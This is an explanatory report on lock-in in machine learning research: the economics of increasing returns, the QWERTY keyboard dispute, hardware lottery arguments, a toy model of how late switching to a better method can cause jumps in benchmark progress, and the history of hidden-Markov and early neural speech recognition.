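# Lock-in to established methods in machine learning, and what it means for forecasting sudden jumps in capability

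## What lock-in and discontinuity mean

In machine learning, people build programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing the rules by hand. Nearly all leading systems today are neural networks. For decades, though, researchers in speech recognition, machine translation and computer vision (recognizing objects in pictures) relied mostly on statistical models and on descriptions of sound, text or images that experts had designed. A few groups kept working on neural networks during that time, and all three fields switched to them in the 2010s.

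There are two competing explanations for why the fields took so long to adopt neural networks. One is that neural networks needed faster computers and larger datasets than anyone had, and the fields adopted them about when they began to work. The other is that the fields had invested so much in their established methods that they neglected a better one for years after it became practical, which economists call lock-in. Which explanation is right matters to people who forecast AI, because a neglected method may arrive late and all at once, causing a sudden jump in what machines can do, known as a discontinuity.

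### Neural networks, training and compute

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units, called neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells. Each neuron takes in numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes a number on. Training means finding good weights. A program gives the network an example, such as a photograph labelled "strawberry", compares the network's answer with the label, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this for millions of examples. The procedure that works out which way to shift each weight is called backpropagation. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), an essay on how equipment determines which research ideas succeed, dates backpropagation to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988.

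Neurons sit in layers, each feeding the next, and a "deep" network has many layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment written by more than 100 experts, gives the standard picture of what depth adds. In an image network, the first layers come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. The network learns these intermediate patterns, called features, during training. Older systems also learned from data, but people had to choose the features first. In an example from *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, a program could use an MRI scan only after someone had translated it into terms such as "inflammation".

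Learning features from raw data takes many more weights, more examples and far more calculation, which the field calls compute. Most of this calculation is multiplying large tables of numbers, a job that many processors can easily share. Graphics processors (GPUs), which engineers developed for video games and film, are much better at this than ordinary processors (CPUs). Hooker cites a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 CPU cores to teach a network to recognise cats. A year later, another group solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

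### Benchmarks and three measures of error

A benchmark is a shared test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four parts: a prediction problem, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation portions, a way of scoring, and a public ranking. The best-known benchmark in computer vision is the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2010. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers published more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories for training. They also released test photographs without the labels, so that nobody could score well by memorising answers.

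Beating the best existing score became the main way to justify a new method; *The Benchmarking Epistemology* borrows the phrase "iron rule" for this. A new method therefore has to beat, from the start, an established method that many people have spent years refining for the same test. Part of the established method's lead is a tuning gap, which comes from that refinement and not from a better underlying idea. Contests can also spread an established method faster. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, think that the US defence research agency's yearly speech contests probably helped the hidden Markov model, a statistical method, to dominate speech recognition by the 1990s, since every laboratory could see which ideas had cut errors the year before.

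Each of the three fields has its own standard score.

In speech recognition, word error rate is the number of words a system got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words actually spoken. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a 13-word telephone utterance in which the system made six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, for an error rate of 10/13, or 76.9%. Because added words count, the rate can pass 100%. It also depends heavily on the material. Around 2023, good systems scored about 1.4% on clearly read audiobooks and 5.8% on telephone calls between strangers, so rates from different years are comparable only if the test is the same.

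BLEU, for translation, measures how closely a system's output matches one or more human translations, and higher is better. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) explain how to compute it in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*. The method finds the shares of the output's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the human version, takes the geometric mean of those four shares, and reduces the result if the output is too short. Suppose the human wrote "the committee approved the new budget on Monday" and the machine wrote "the committee passed the new budget on Monday". The shares are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 2/5, and the score is about 0.59, usually reported as 59. The machine loses 41 points for using a good synonym, but such penalties tend to even out over a whole test set. When 20 people rated Chinese-to-English translations by three systems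 and two human translators, BLEU's correlation with the ratings of the native English speakers among them was 0.99, though this is a small sample of only five translators.

Top-5 error is the share of pictures for which the correct label is not among a system's five best guesses. Systems get five guesses because each ImageNet picture has only one label, even if it shows several objects. If a photograph labelled "strawberry" also contains an apple, a system that guesses "apple" first and "strawberry" second is counted as correct. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the ImageNet contest's winning top-5 error as 28.2% in 2010 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person.

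### Lock-in and sensible waiting

A paradigm is a general method that a research field shares, together with the tools, data and tests developed around it. Writers on AI took this sense of the word from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. The incumbent is the method that most of a field uses at a given time, and a challenger is a rival method that later replaces it or might do so. In speech recognition in 2000, the hidden Markov model was the incumbent and the neural network was the challenger. Today the incumbent in most of AI is the transformer, a type of neural network that computes how relevant each part of its input is to the other parts.

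The idea of lock-in comes from economics. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled technologies that improve as more people adopt them, and showed that chance events can steer an economy onto a path that is hard to leave and not necessarily efficient. Railway gauge is an example. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, traces the standard width of 4 feet 8½ inches to horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. Engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge, but the standard persists because wheels must fit the track, railway companies want their lines to connect with neighbouring ones, and nobody replaces all the track and trains at once.

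A research field invests in software, labelled data, courses and people whose skills suit one method. Lock-in means staying with that method because the earlier investment makes switching unattractive, even when a challenger has better prospects. A field that ignores a method which cannot yet work is not locked in, and it may be right to wait. For example, Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose computer in the 1830s, but nobody could then make its parts precisely enough, so engineers who ignored the design were not locked in.

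Economists have argued over this distinction for decades. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis complain that the literature confuses choices that merely look bad in hindsight with mistakes that people could have recognised and fixed at the time. Their example is the contest between two videotape formats, VHS and Beta. If buyers settled on VHS before anyone knew that Beta would turn out better, the outcome would be regrettable, but no one would have erred. It would be an avoidable mistake if most buyers already preferred Beta and each bought VHS only because they did not know that the others agreed. Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that such mistakes often last, because someone can usually profit by correcting them. Puffert replies that the interesting cases mostly involve imperfect foresight, which made a remedy impossible.

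Hooker attributes the delay in neural networks' success mainly to the wait for suitable hardware. Most of the algorithms were ready by the end of the 1980s, but on CPUs "it simply wasn't possible" to train networks with many layers. If that fully explains the delay, there was little lock-in.

This explanation may be incomplete. A field learns whether a challenger has good prospects only by trying it, and can stay ignorant indefinitely if it funds no trials. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a model of this by the economist Robin Cowan, in which each trial both improves a technology and reduces doubt about its merits, so adopters may settle on the worse option too early. They treat the resulting error as avoidable in principle, because a planner who considered the long term would have funded more experiments. That reading suits a research field better than people buying video recorders, because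 finding out which methods work is the field's job.

The other reason concerns data. Researchers decide which datasets to build, whereas GPUs came from outside the field. Before ImageNet, a standard image collection, Caltech 101, commonly provided 15 to 30 training pictures per category. The leading yearly contest in 2010 used 19,737 pictures, compared with 1,461,406 in the first ImageNet challenge. A lack of data can be a real limit, or it can arise because a field's established methods gave researchers no reason to collect more. The cautious approach is to take each year's hardware and data as given and count only the remaining delay as lock-in.

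### Three dates and the avoidable delay

We can compare fields using three dates: first demonstration, when someone first showed that the challenger worked at all; parity, when it first matched the incumbent on a standard test; and displacement, when most leading systems used it. In image recognition, researchers first trained convolutional networks (which pass the same small filter over every part of a picture) with backpropagation in 1989. One such network won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin, and Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of 2013 entries used convolutional networks. Parity therefore came about 23 years after first demonstration, and displacement came one year after parity.

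Those 23 years include some when the challenger could not have won, so they overstate lock-in. Avoidable delay runs from when a challenger could first have won with existing hardware and data to when the field adopted it. In an invented example, someone demonstrates a method in 1990 and the field adopts it in 2012, but from 2005 a competent team with the computers and data available would have beaten the incumbent. Of the 22 years of total delay, 15 were spent waiting for adequate computers and data, and 7 were avoidable.

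No archive records the 2005 date, because it is a claim about something that did not happen, and Hooker concedes that such claims are hard to model. Researchers can partly test it by running methods again under the limits of an earlier year, but they must still judge how much effort to allow the hypothetical team. In the 1990s, for example, speech recognition systems that combined a neural network with a hidden Markov model came close to the incumbent's accuracy, but Jurafsky and Martin note that one group had to design its own circuit boards to train the largest of them. The start of the avoidable delay could move by years depending on whether custom boards count as "existing hardware".

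### Discontinuity

This report uses the definition of discontinuity from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of historical technologies by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. A discontinuity is abrupt progress far above what the earlier trend would suggest, and its size is the number of years by which the progress came early. For example, if a record of 600 units has been rising by two units a year and someone reaches 800 five years later, that is 100 years of progress in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls discontinuities of 10 to 100 years moderate and bigger ones large.

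Fast progress can be continuous. If a quantity has been doubling every year, the next doubling is no surprise. Between 1984 and 2018, the best chess programs went from well below the best human players to far above them without jumping more than ten years ahead of trend. A jump can also coincide with a lasting change in the rate of progress. In 1956 a British experimental jet, the Fairey Delta 2, put the airspeed record 19 years ahead of trend, and the record's average growth then rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour each year.

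Whether a jump counts as a discontinuity depends on how one draws the earlier trend. AI Impacts found eleven discontinuities in the tonnage of British warships when it assumed linear or exponential growth, as is usual, and none when it fitted a curve whose growth rate itself rises. The answer also depends on what the result is compared with. AI Impacts measured the 2012 ImageNet result, the usual example of a sudden breakthrough, against the two previous contests and found a jump equal to less than ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

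### Two questions, and why forecasters ask them

Once hardware and data had made the change possible, how long did established methods delay it, and did the delay make the jump larger? A delay could enlarge the jump because a benchmark's record curve shows only the best system of each year. If researchers switch to a challenger as soon as it matches the record, progress may speed up from there without a jump. If they neglect it for five more years while computers get cheaper, the performance it could reach keeps rising unmeasured, and the first serious attempt may land well above the record. But nobody refines a neglected method, so it may also be less developed than it would have been with steady work, which could make the jump smaller.

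A common way to predict AI progress is to plot the scores of leading systems and extend the line. But a method that nobody is funding has no scores to plot, so a steady trend line alone cannot show whether no better method exists or whether one exists and nobody has paid to test it. This problem may be worse now than it was in the 1990s. The CPUs of that decade suited neural networks badly, but they weren't designed around the rival statistical methods either, whereas companies now build chips specifically for the dominant kind of network. Hooker describes capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition, which run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on the specialised chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, in which a model repeatedly refines a whole passage instead of writing it word by word. Hardware tuned to transformers could leave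 text diffusion neglected even if it were better in the long run.

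## Theory: why a field keeps a weaker method, and when that makes the switch abrupt

A researcher can pick the most promising method for every project and still help keep the field on a worse path, because a method becomes more useful as more people fix its bugs, write software for it and teach it to students. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. Brian Arthur's 1989 model of competing technologies is the standard account of its effects and is simple enough to work through by hand.

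### Arthur's model of competing technologies

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. People arrive one at a time as their old equipment wears out, and each must choose A or B and then keep it. Half of them, the R-types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, naturally prefer B. Every adoption also improves a technology a little for later adopters, because its makers learn from its use. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an early version of the 1989 article, set out the payoffs like this:

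| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S-type | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Here n_A and n_B count the people who have already chosen each technology, and r and s are the value each type gets from each earlier adoption. R-types have a_R > b_R, and S-types have b_S > a_S. Arthur assumed that an observer knows all of this except the order in which people arrive, so to the observer each newcomer is equally likely to be either type.

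An invented example shows how the market tips. Suppose that before anyone has adopted either technology, R-types get 10 from A and 7 from B, while S-types get 8 from A and 10 from B. Each earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff. At first R-types choose A and S-types choose B, so A's lead rises or falls by one with each arrival, like a coin toss. If A happens to get 21 adopters ahead, its lead is worth 2.1 points, which outweighs the S-types' 2-point preference for B. The next S-type then chooses A, as does everyone afterwards, so the lead keeps growing. B can win in the same way, but it needs a lead of 31 because R-types prefer A by 3 points.

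In symbols, A takes over when its lead exceeds (b_S − a_S)/s, and B takes over when its lead exceeds (a_R − b_R)/r. Between these limits, the lead changes like a running total of coin tosses, so it eventually reaches one of them and one technology ends up with the whole market. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online guide, links this to the "gambler's ruin" problem, in which two players bet on coin tosses until one is broke. A's chance of winning is B's threshold divided by the sum of the two thresholds, here 30/(20 + 30), or about 60%, and the contest lasts a little over 600 adoptions on average.

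The average payoff before the adoption bonus is 9 if everyone ends up with A and 8.5 if everyone ends up with B. So in about two histories out of five, the market settles on the technology that is worse on average, even though no one in the market made a mistake.

Another of Arthur's examples involves no luck. As Liebowitz and Margolis retell it, the first adopter gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, but B improves faster with use and becomes the better technology once more than 30 people have adopted it. Each newcomer compares the two as they are now and picks A, which makes A more attractive to the next person, so B never gets its first user.

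This makes it hard to judge a past contest by today's winner. Petrol cars are better than steam cars now, but engineers have spent more than a century improving petrol cars and very little time on steam. Arthur notes that petrol gained its decisive edge in North America between about 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily ahead and larger manufacturers switched to them. A NASA study in 1970 concluded that a steam engine could weigh about as much as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel. Arthur warns against trusting such engineering claims too far, but part of petrol's lead is plainly a tuning gap.

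Increasing returns do not always lead to lock-in. If both technologies eventually stop improving with use, they can share the market indefinitely. Arthur also deliberately left time out of the model, so payoffs depend only on how many people have adopted. In the model, a technology without users stays as good as it was at the start, which is unrealistic for machine learning.

### The typewriter keyboard and the dispute over it

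The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, who spent six years rearranging the keys of his typewriter so that its metal typebars would jam less often. Remington took over manufacturing in 1873, but sales were poor, and the United States probably had few more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival machines without typebars soon appeared, some with the letters DHIATENSOR in the main row, which are enough to write over 70% of English words.

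QWERTY won anyway, and David attributes this to touch typing. When people began typing without looking at the keys, in the late 1880s, they learned on Remingtons. Offices then wanted machines that existing typists could use, and new typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had. Typewriter makers could change their keys cheaply, whereas typists could not easily unlearn a layout, so the makers adopted QWERTY. David thought this was a bad result. He cited wartime US Navy experiments with a layout that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s, in which the extra speed supposedly repaid the cost of retraining a group of typists within ten days.

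Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reexamined the evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* and concluded that QWERTY "is about as good a design as any alternative". Their shorter article in Reason, *Typing Errors* (1996), describes a flaw in a Navy study that had favored the Dvorak keyboard. The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak, and their speed rose by 75%, compared with 28% for 18 typists given more QWERTY training. But the Navy measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Averaging the early tests alone removed almost half of the QWERTY group's gain. Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

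In the 1950s a US government agency commissioned a more careful test from Earle Strong of Pennsylvania State University. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of four-hour sessions to type as fast on Dvorak as they had on QWERTY. Strong then gave more training to them and to ten QWERTY typists of matching skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. A study by Leonard West supports David's side, so the dispute is not fully settled, but most of the studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put the difference between the keyboards at a few percent or less.

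Kay, in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, doubts the story for another reason. On early Remingtons, adjacent typebars were prone to jam when a typist hit them in quick succession. Kay counted how often consecutive letters in Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* would fall on adjacent typebars, and found 158 cases with the QWERTY layout, 5,099 with Dvorak's and 9,649 with an alphabetical one. QWERTY therefore solved Sholes's problem very well, and later typists inherited it after better machines had removed the problem.

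Arthur thought lock-in most often happens in practice because people adopt a technology that suits the conditions of the day, and adapt their equipment and skills to it, before the conditions change. His examples include the programming language FORTRAN, which programmers adopted in the 1950s for sound engineering reasons. The history of machine learning may fit this pattern better than it fits the coin-tossing model. Statistical methods may well have been the right choice on the computers of the 1980s, so the question is why researchers stayed with them after the computers changed.

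Strong's control group is the part of the keyboard dispute that applies best to research fields. Almost any method improves with practice, so a fair comparison gives the established method and the challenger the same amount of it. The Navy study was biased toward the challenger, but comparisons in a research field are usually biased toward the established method, which has had years of practice while the challenger has had almost none.

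Liebowitz and Margolis argue that someone can usually profit by correcting a bad outcome. To support this, they recast Arthur's example of 10 against 4 as firms choosing between two towns, each of which becomes more attractive as firms move in. If 100 firms will eventually come, a landowner in town A can afford to spend at most 1,450 on attracting the early ones, while a landowner in town B can afford 2,090. The landowner in town B can therefore outbid the other, and the firms end up in the better town.

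This works only if someone owns the better option. Arthur limited his model to technologies that are open to everyone, leaving out patents and trade secrets, and most published research methods are open in this sense. A laboratory that revives a neglected method can gain prestige or, if it is a company, a better product, but its rivals can copy the method as soon as they read the paper. The laboratory therefore has some incentive to correct the field's mistake, but a weaker one than the landowner has.

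### Increasing returns in machine learning

In a research field, the adopters are researchers choosing a method for their next project, and the payoff is roughly the chance of a publishable improvement from a year's work. Some prefer the incumbent and others the challenger, depending partly on what they studied. Each project that uses a method raises the payoff for the next one in several ways.

The tuning gap is the simplest reason a field keeps a weaker method. A researcher can set a record by making one small improvement to the incumbent, but gets no credit for work on the challenger until it has closed the whole gap.

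Software has a similar effect. Hooker describes how, until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to master Lisp or Prolog, programming languages suited to programs built from logical rules. Neural networks were awkward to write in these languages, so most neural network researchers used lower-level ones such as C++. Matlab, which was more convenient, appeared in 1992, but tools built for neural networks, such as Lush and Torch, appeared only in the early 2000s. The quality of code also affects how good a method looks. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026), on machine learning for simulating atoms, warns that the same algorithm can run ten times faster or slower depending on how it is implemented.

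Training people is another investment that suits one method. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) extends Hooker's argument to companies using AI to write software. An approach's success there depends on the company's existing engineering skills and production systems, as well as on the hardware and software on the market.

Hardware is probably the hardest to change. Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. A new chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and it recovers that cost only if people keep using it for more than three years. Chip makers therefore design for methods that are already popular. In the 1980s and 1990s, most of the specialised AI machines in use favoured logic programming. A few groups built chips for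 neural networks, but these had no consumer market to pay for improved versions and soon disappeared.

The same loop now favours the transformer. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) points out that the calculations in a transformer suit GPUs unusually well. A model that trains efficiently attracts more benchmarks, better tools and more investment, until its dominance looks inevitable. The essay adds that this does not prove that any alternative is better. *Beyond Moore's Law* notes that concentrating on methods that suit existing hardware can also speed up progress, as it did once deep learning moved to GPUs. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises researchers to write algorithms for hardware that does not exist yet, which gives manufacturers a reason to build it.

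David thinks economics itself has been locked in. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, he argued that economists resisted his approach because of the sunk costs of what they had already learned. Arthur's experience looks similar. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, four leading journals rejected his 1983 paper over six years, and it now has more than 12,000 citations. Both men are interested parties, and journals reject papers for many reasons, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

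Some of these advantages fade. Each new round of tuning tends to help less than the one before, and a general-purpose software library can serve several methods at once. Researchers can also change their minds, whereas Arthur's adopters keep what they bought. The biggest difference is that cheaper computers improve even a neglected learning algorithm, whereas in Arthur's model a technology that nobody adopts never improves. Lock-in in machine learning is therefore likely to end, and the length of the delay determines how abrupt the switch is.

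### Growing up in a niche

Challengers often survive the delay by being useful elsewhere. *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change* (Levinthal, 1998) borrows an idea from evolutionary biology to explain how technologies can develop gradually and still seem to arrive suddenly. In this account, the critical event is usually speciation, when people apply an existing technology to a new use, rather than a transformation of the technology itself. The new use rewards different qualities and may bring in more money, so a new form of the technology can develop there. That form may then spread to other uses and drive out older technologies. Levinthal applies the idea to wireless communication, from Heinrich Hertz's laboratory experiments to mobile telephones.

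GPUs fit this account well. Gamers paid for decades of improvements to them before a few researchers began using them to train neural networks in the 2000s. The neural-network chips of the early 1990s were designed for the task, but they had no other market to support them while they were still weak. Neural networks also had niches. The early GPU work that Hooker cites includes a 2006 paper on processing documents and a 2010 paper on handwritten digits, both much smaller problems than recognising any object in any photograph.

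Levinthal's account also explains why a change can surprise the people it affects most. The new form improves steadily and visibly in its niche, but there is nothing to measure in the main market until it is good enough to compete there. A forecaster who follows only the main benchmark will see it arrive suddenly, though following the niche might have given them years of warning.

### When a late switch produces a jump

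A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how a delay can turn steady progress into a jump.

Let C be the compute used to train a system. Suppose the incumbent's error is a_i C^(−α_i) and the challenger's is a_c C^(−α_c), where a is the error at the smallest scale, C = 1, and α describes how quickly error falls as compute grows. The challenger starts out worse (a_c > a_i) but gains more from compute (α_c > α_i). It is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its advantage grows with compute.

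The two methods are equally good where a_i C^(−α_i) = a_c C^(−α_c). Rearranging gives C^(α_c − α_i) = a_c/a_i, so the curves cross at

C* = (a_c/a_i)^(1/(α_c − α_i)).

Suppose the incumbent's exponent is 0.1, the challenger's is 0.2, and the challenger starts with twice the incumbent's error. Then C* is 2^10, or 1,024 times the starting compute. If compute grows fourfold each year, the field gets there in five years, and until then ignoring the challenger doesn't worsen benchmark results. An exponent of 0.1 is plausible. Hooker compares two versions of the Inception image network. The larger has nearly twice as many weights, 41.1 million against 21.8 million, and its ImageNet accuracy is 80% against 78.8%. If we use weights as a stand-in for compute, the exponent is about 0.09.

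Suppose both methods have an error of 20% when they cross. If compute grows fourfold a year, the incumbent's error falls by 13% each year and the challenger's by 24%.

| Years after crossing | Incumbent's error | Challenger's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 17.4% | 15.2% |
| 2 | 15.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 13.2% | 8.7% |
| 4 | 11.5% | 6.6% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 1.3% |

If the field switches at the crossing, the record goes from 20% to 15.2% to 11.5%. Progress is faster than before, but no single result is a large jump. If the field switches five years late, the record falls gradually to 10% and then drops to 5% at once. The incumbent would not have reached 5% until year 10, so the drop is a five-year discontinuity.

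Once the two methods have equal error, the challenger needs d years to reach an error that the incumbent would take d·α_c/α_i years to reach. A field that switches d years late therefore jumps ahead by d(α_c/α_i − 1) years of the incumbent's progress. With exponents of 0.1 and 0.2 and a delay of five years, that is 5 × (2 − 1) = 5 years. Faster growth in compute doesn't change this number, because it speeds up both methods in the same proportion, but it does make the drop in error larger. If compute only doubled each year, switching five years late would cut error by 29% instead of 50%, and the jump would still be five years.

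Neglecting a better method for a few years does not automatically produce a historic jump. AI Impacts counts a discontinuity as moderate only if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. At these exponents, a jump that large would take a ten-year delay. A five-year delay would be enough only if the challenger's exponent were three times the incumbent's.

The calculation also connects the size of the jump to the cost of switching. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* gives the general condition that people stay with an old technology unless the gain from the new one, discounted over time, exceeds the cost of changing. Suppose researchers will retrain and rewrite their software only for a method that halves their error. If the established method's exponent is 0.1 and the challenger's is 0.2, they wait five years and see a five-year jump. If the challenger's exponent is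 0.3, they wait only two and a half years, but the jump is still 2.5 × (3 − 1) = 5 years. When researchers know how good the challenger is and hold out for a fixed gain, a faster challenger shortens the wait without changing the jump, and only a higher cost of switching makes the jump bigger.

If nobody is testing the challenger, as can happen in the model from Cowan's *Tortoises and Hares* (1991), the gap keeps widening until somebody tries the challenger, perhaps by chance. The size of the jump therefore depends on how long the method goes untested.

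### What spreads the jump out, and what hides the crossing

The five-year jump assumes that the whole field moves its compute to the challenger at once. Usually a small group tries it first, on a small budget. In the example, a group that tests the challenger in year 5 with 1/32 of the incumbent's compute gets an error of 10%, because 32^0.2 is 2. That ties the record, so most people will see no reason to change.

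Suppose the tie does attract some interest, and the challenger's share of compute rises steadily over the next three years until it matches what the incumbent had. The record then falls from 10% to about 6.0%, 3.6% and 2.2%. That is eleven years of the incumbent's progress in three years, but no single year stands out, so a forecaster would see three very good years in a row and no jump.

Hybrid systems also break up the jump. Researchers often use the challenger to replace just one component of the incumbent. If this hybrid gets half of the benefit, measured in years of progress, then in year 5 it lowers the error from 10% to 7.1%, and replacing the remaining parts later lowers it to 5%. The five-year jump becomes two jumps of two and a half years. If researchers adopt the hybrid before year 5, the first jump is smaller.

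Tuning is harder to deal with, because it changes where the crossing appears to be. Suppose the challenger and the incumbent would be equally good in year 0 with equal tuning, but years of refinement have already halved the incumbent's error to 10%. The untuned challenger does not catch up until year 5, when both reach 5%. If the field follows the published results and switches in year 5, it sees no jump at that point. If researchers then tune the challenger and also halve its error, they gain the equivalent of another five years of the incumbent's progress. This gain appears as a sudden jump or a gradual speed-up, depending on how long the tuning takes. Poor code has the same effect. If the challenger's software runs ten times slower than it should, its error is about 58% higher, which delays the apparent crossing by more than three years.

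Whether those five years count as avoidable delay depends on how much effort we assume the alternative received. A small group working on it in year 0 would have got worse results than the established method, but if the field had divided its effort evenly, the two methods would have performed equally well. People who disagree about lock-in in a particular field may only disagree about which comparison to make.

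The smooth curves are a simplification too. Some test questions have wrong labels or no clear answer, so error can't fall to zero. As the best systems approach this minimum, a lead of several years may amount to a fraction of a percentage point. A late switch can therefore look minor on an old benchmark but matter a great deal on a harder one.

A field can also see a jump without having neglected anything. In the calculation, both methods had the same compute, but new hardware may help only one of them. Suppose that, just as the challenger catches up with the incumbent, a new type of chip lets the challenger use 64 times as much compute and does nothing for the incumbent. The challenger's error falls by a factor of 64^0.2, or about 2.3, which equals six years of the incumbent's progress. The field adopts the challenger that same year, and the jump in the record is bigger than the one that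 five years of neglect produced. Researchers began training neural networks on GPUs in the 2000s, only a few years before the fields switched, so a jump in the record from that period could come from neglect, from the new chips or from both.

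## Speech recognition before and after deep networks

For about twenty years, researchers tested neural networks on the same public speech tests as the statistical method the networks eventually replaced. The results show how far behind neural networks were at each stage, and give some idea of why.

### The hidden Markov system

A speech recogniser looks for the words that best explain a recording. From about 1990 until the early 2010s, nearly every leading system combined two estimates to find them: how probable the sound would be if someone had said a particular sentence, and how probable it is that anyone would say that sentence. The system chose the word sequence W with the highest value of

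P(X | W) · P(W)^κ

where X is the recording and κ is a weight that engineers set by trial and error.

An n-gram language model supplied P(W). It estimates the probability of each word from the one, two or three words before it, using counts from a large collection of text. "Recognize speech" and "wreck a nice beach" sound similar, but the model gives the first a much higher probability.

To compute P(X | W), the system cut the recording into frames, usually one every 10 milliseconds, and described each with 39 numbers, 13 for the balance of loud and quiet frequencies and 26 for how those 13 were changing. A hidden Markov model then treated each phone (a single speech sound) as a chain of three states, roughly its beginning, middle and end. At every frame the model stayed in the same state or moved to the next, so one chain could fit both long and short versions of a vowel. A Gaussian mixture,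 a weighted sum of bell curves, scored how well each frame fitted each state. Each curve represented one typical way the state could sound.

People pronounce a phone differently depending on its neighbours. The t in "tree" is closer to a "ch" than the t in "top". Engineers therefore wanted a separate chain for every combination of a phone with its left and right neighbours. Forty phones give 64,000 combinations and 192,000 states, most of which rarely occur in the training recordings, so a clustering program grouped similar states into shared states called senones and gave each senone a single mixture. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a joint review by researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, describes a strong system with 9,304 senones and 40 curves for each. Every curve needs 39 means, 39 spreads and a weight,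 so this part of the system had 9,304 × 40 × 79 adjustable numbers, or about 29.4 million.

This design has practical advantages. An algorithm from the 1970s, expectation-maximisation, fits its numbers reliably, and engineers can spread the work over a cluster of ordinary computers. They can add more curves when they have more data, and shift the curves to suit a new speaker. In *Why has (reasonably accurate) Automatic Speech Recognition been so hard to achieve?*, Wegmann and Gillick (2010) think a key turning point was Kai-Fu Lee's doctoral thesis, in which Lee clearly explained how to train such a system and applied it to a public test set from DARPA, the US defence research agency.

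Discriminative training then extended the lead. Ordinary training adjusts the curves to make the recorded sounds as probable as possible under the correct transcript. Discriminative training adjusts them to raise the score of the correct transcript relative to the wrong transcripts that the system rates most likely. In Wegmann and Gillick's experiments with a deliberately small system on read newspaper sentences, discriminative training cut the word error rate from 18% to 12%.

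In 2010, Wegmann and Gillick, who both worked at the speech company Nuance, still called the hidden Markov model "the consensus model of choice". They also thought everyone had always known that its central assumption was false. The model assumes that, once the state is known, each frame is independent of the frames around it. But a hoarse speaker is still hoarse 10 milliseconds later, so neighboring frames carry much of the same information. The model therefore counts a vowel lasting 20 frames as 20 separate pieces of evidence, when it is closer to one or two. The weight κ is used largely to make up for this overcounting.

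Wegmann, Gillick and colleagues studied how many recognition errors came from the false assumption that successive frames of speech are independent. Around 2000, they generated artificial speech from a trained hidden Markov model, so that the assumption held exactly, and concluded that recognisers would make very few errors if real speech behaved the same way. In 2010 they returned to the question with real frames, shuffled so that successive frames in a test recording became independent.

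They found that discriminative training improved recognition even on artificial speech that fitted the model perfectly, which should have been impossible. They had mistakenly left κ at its usual setting, which is wrong for independent frames, and the training was correcting for this through thousands of small changes to the curves. They suspected that on real speech, too, it was partly compensating for the model's false assumption that frames are independent.

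By then, Wegmann and Gillick wrote, gains from discriminative training and larger datasets had slowed and might have run their course. Machines got around 15% of words wrong in natural conversation, while an older survey had put people at about 4%. Their list of alternatives that researchers had explored included segmental models and graphical models, which are both statistical methods, but not neural networks.

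Whether this was lock-in depends on how good the neural alternative was, or could have been.

### The first neural systems

Bourlard and Morgan published the basic design in 1989 in *A Continuous Speech Recognition System Embedding MLP into HMM*. They kept the hidden Markov model and replaced only the Gaussian mixtures with a neural network, which took several neighbouring frames as input and estimated which phone the speaker was producing. Researchers call this a hybrid system.

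The network estimates the probability of a phone given the sound, but the hidden Markov model requires the probability of the sound given the phone. By Bayes' rule, dividing the network's estimate by the phone's overall frequency gives the required probability, up to a factor that is the same for every phone. Suppose the network gives a frame a 40% chance of being silence and a 20% chance of being a v. If silence makes up 20% of all frames and v only 1%, the scores are 2 and 20, so the frame counts as much stronger evidence for v.

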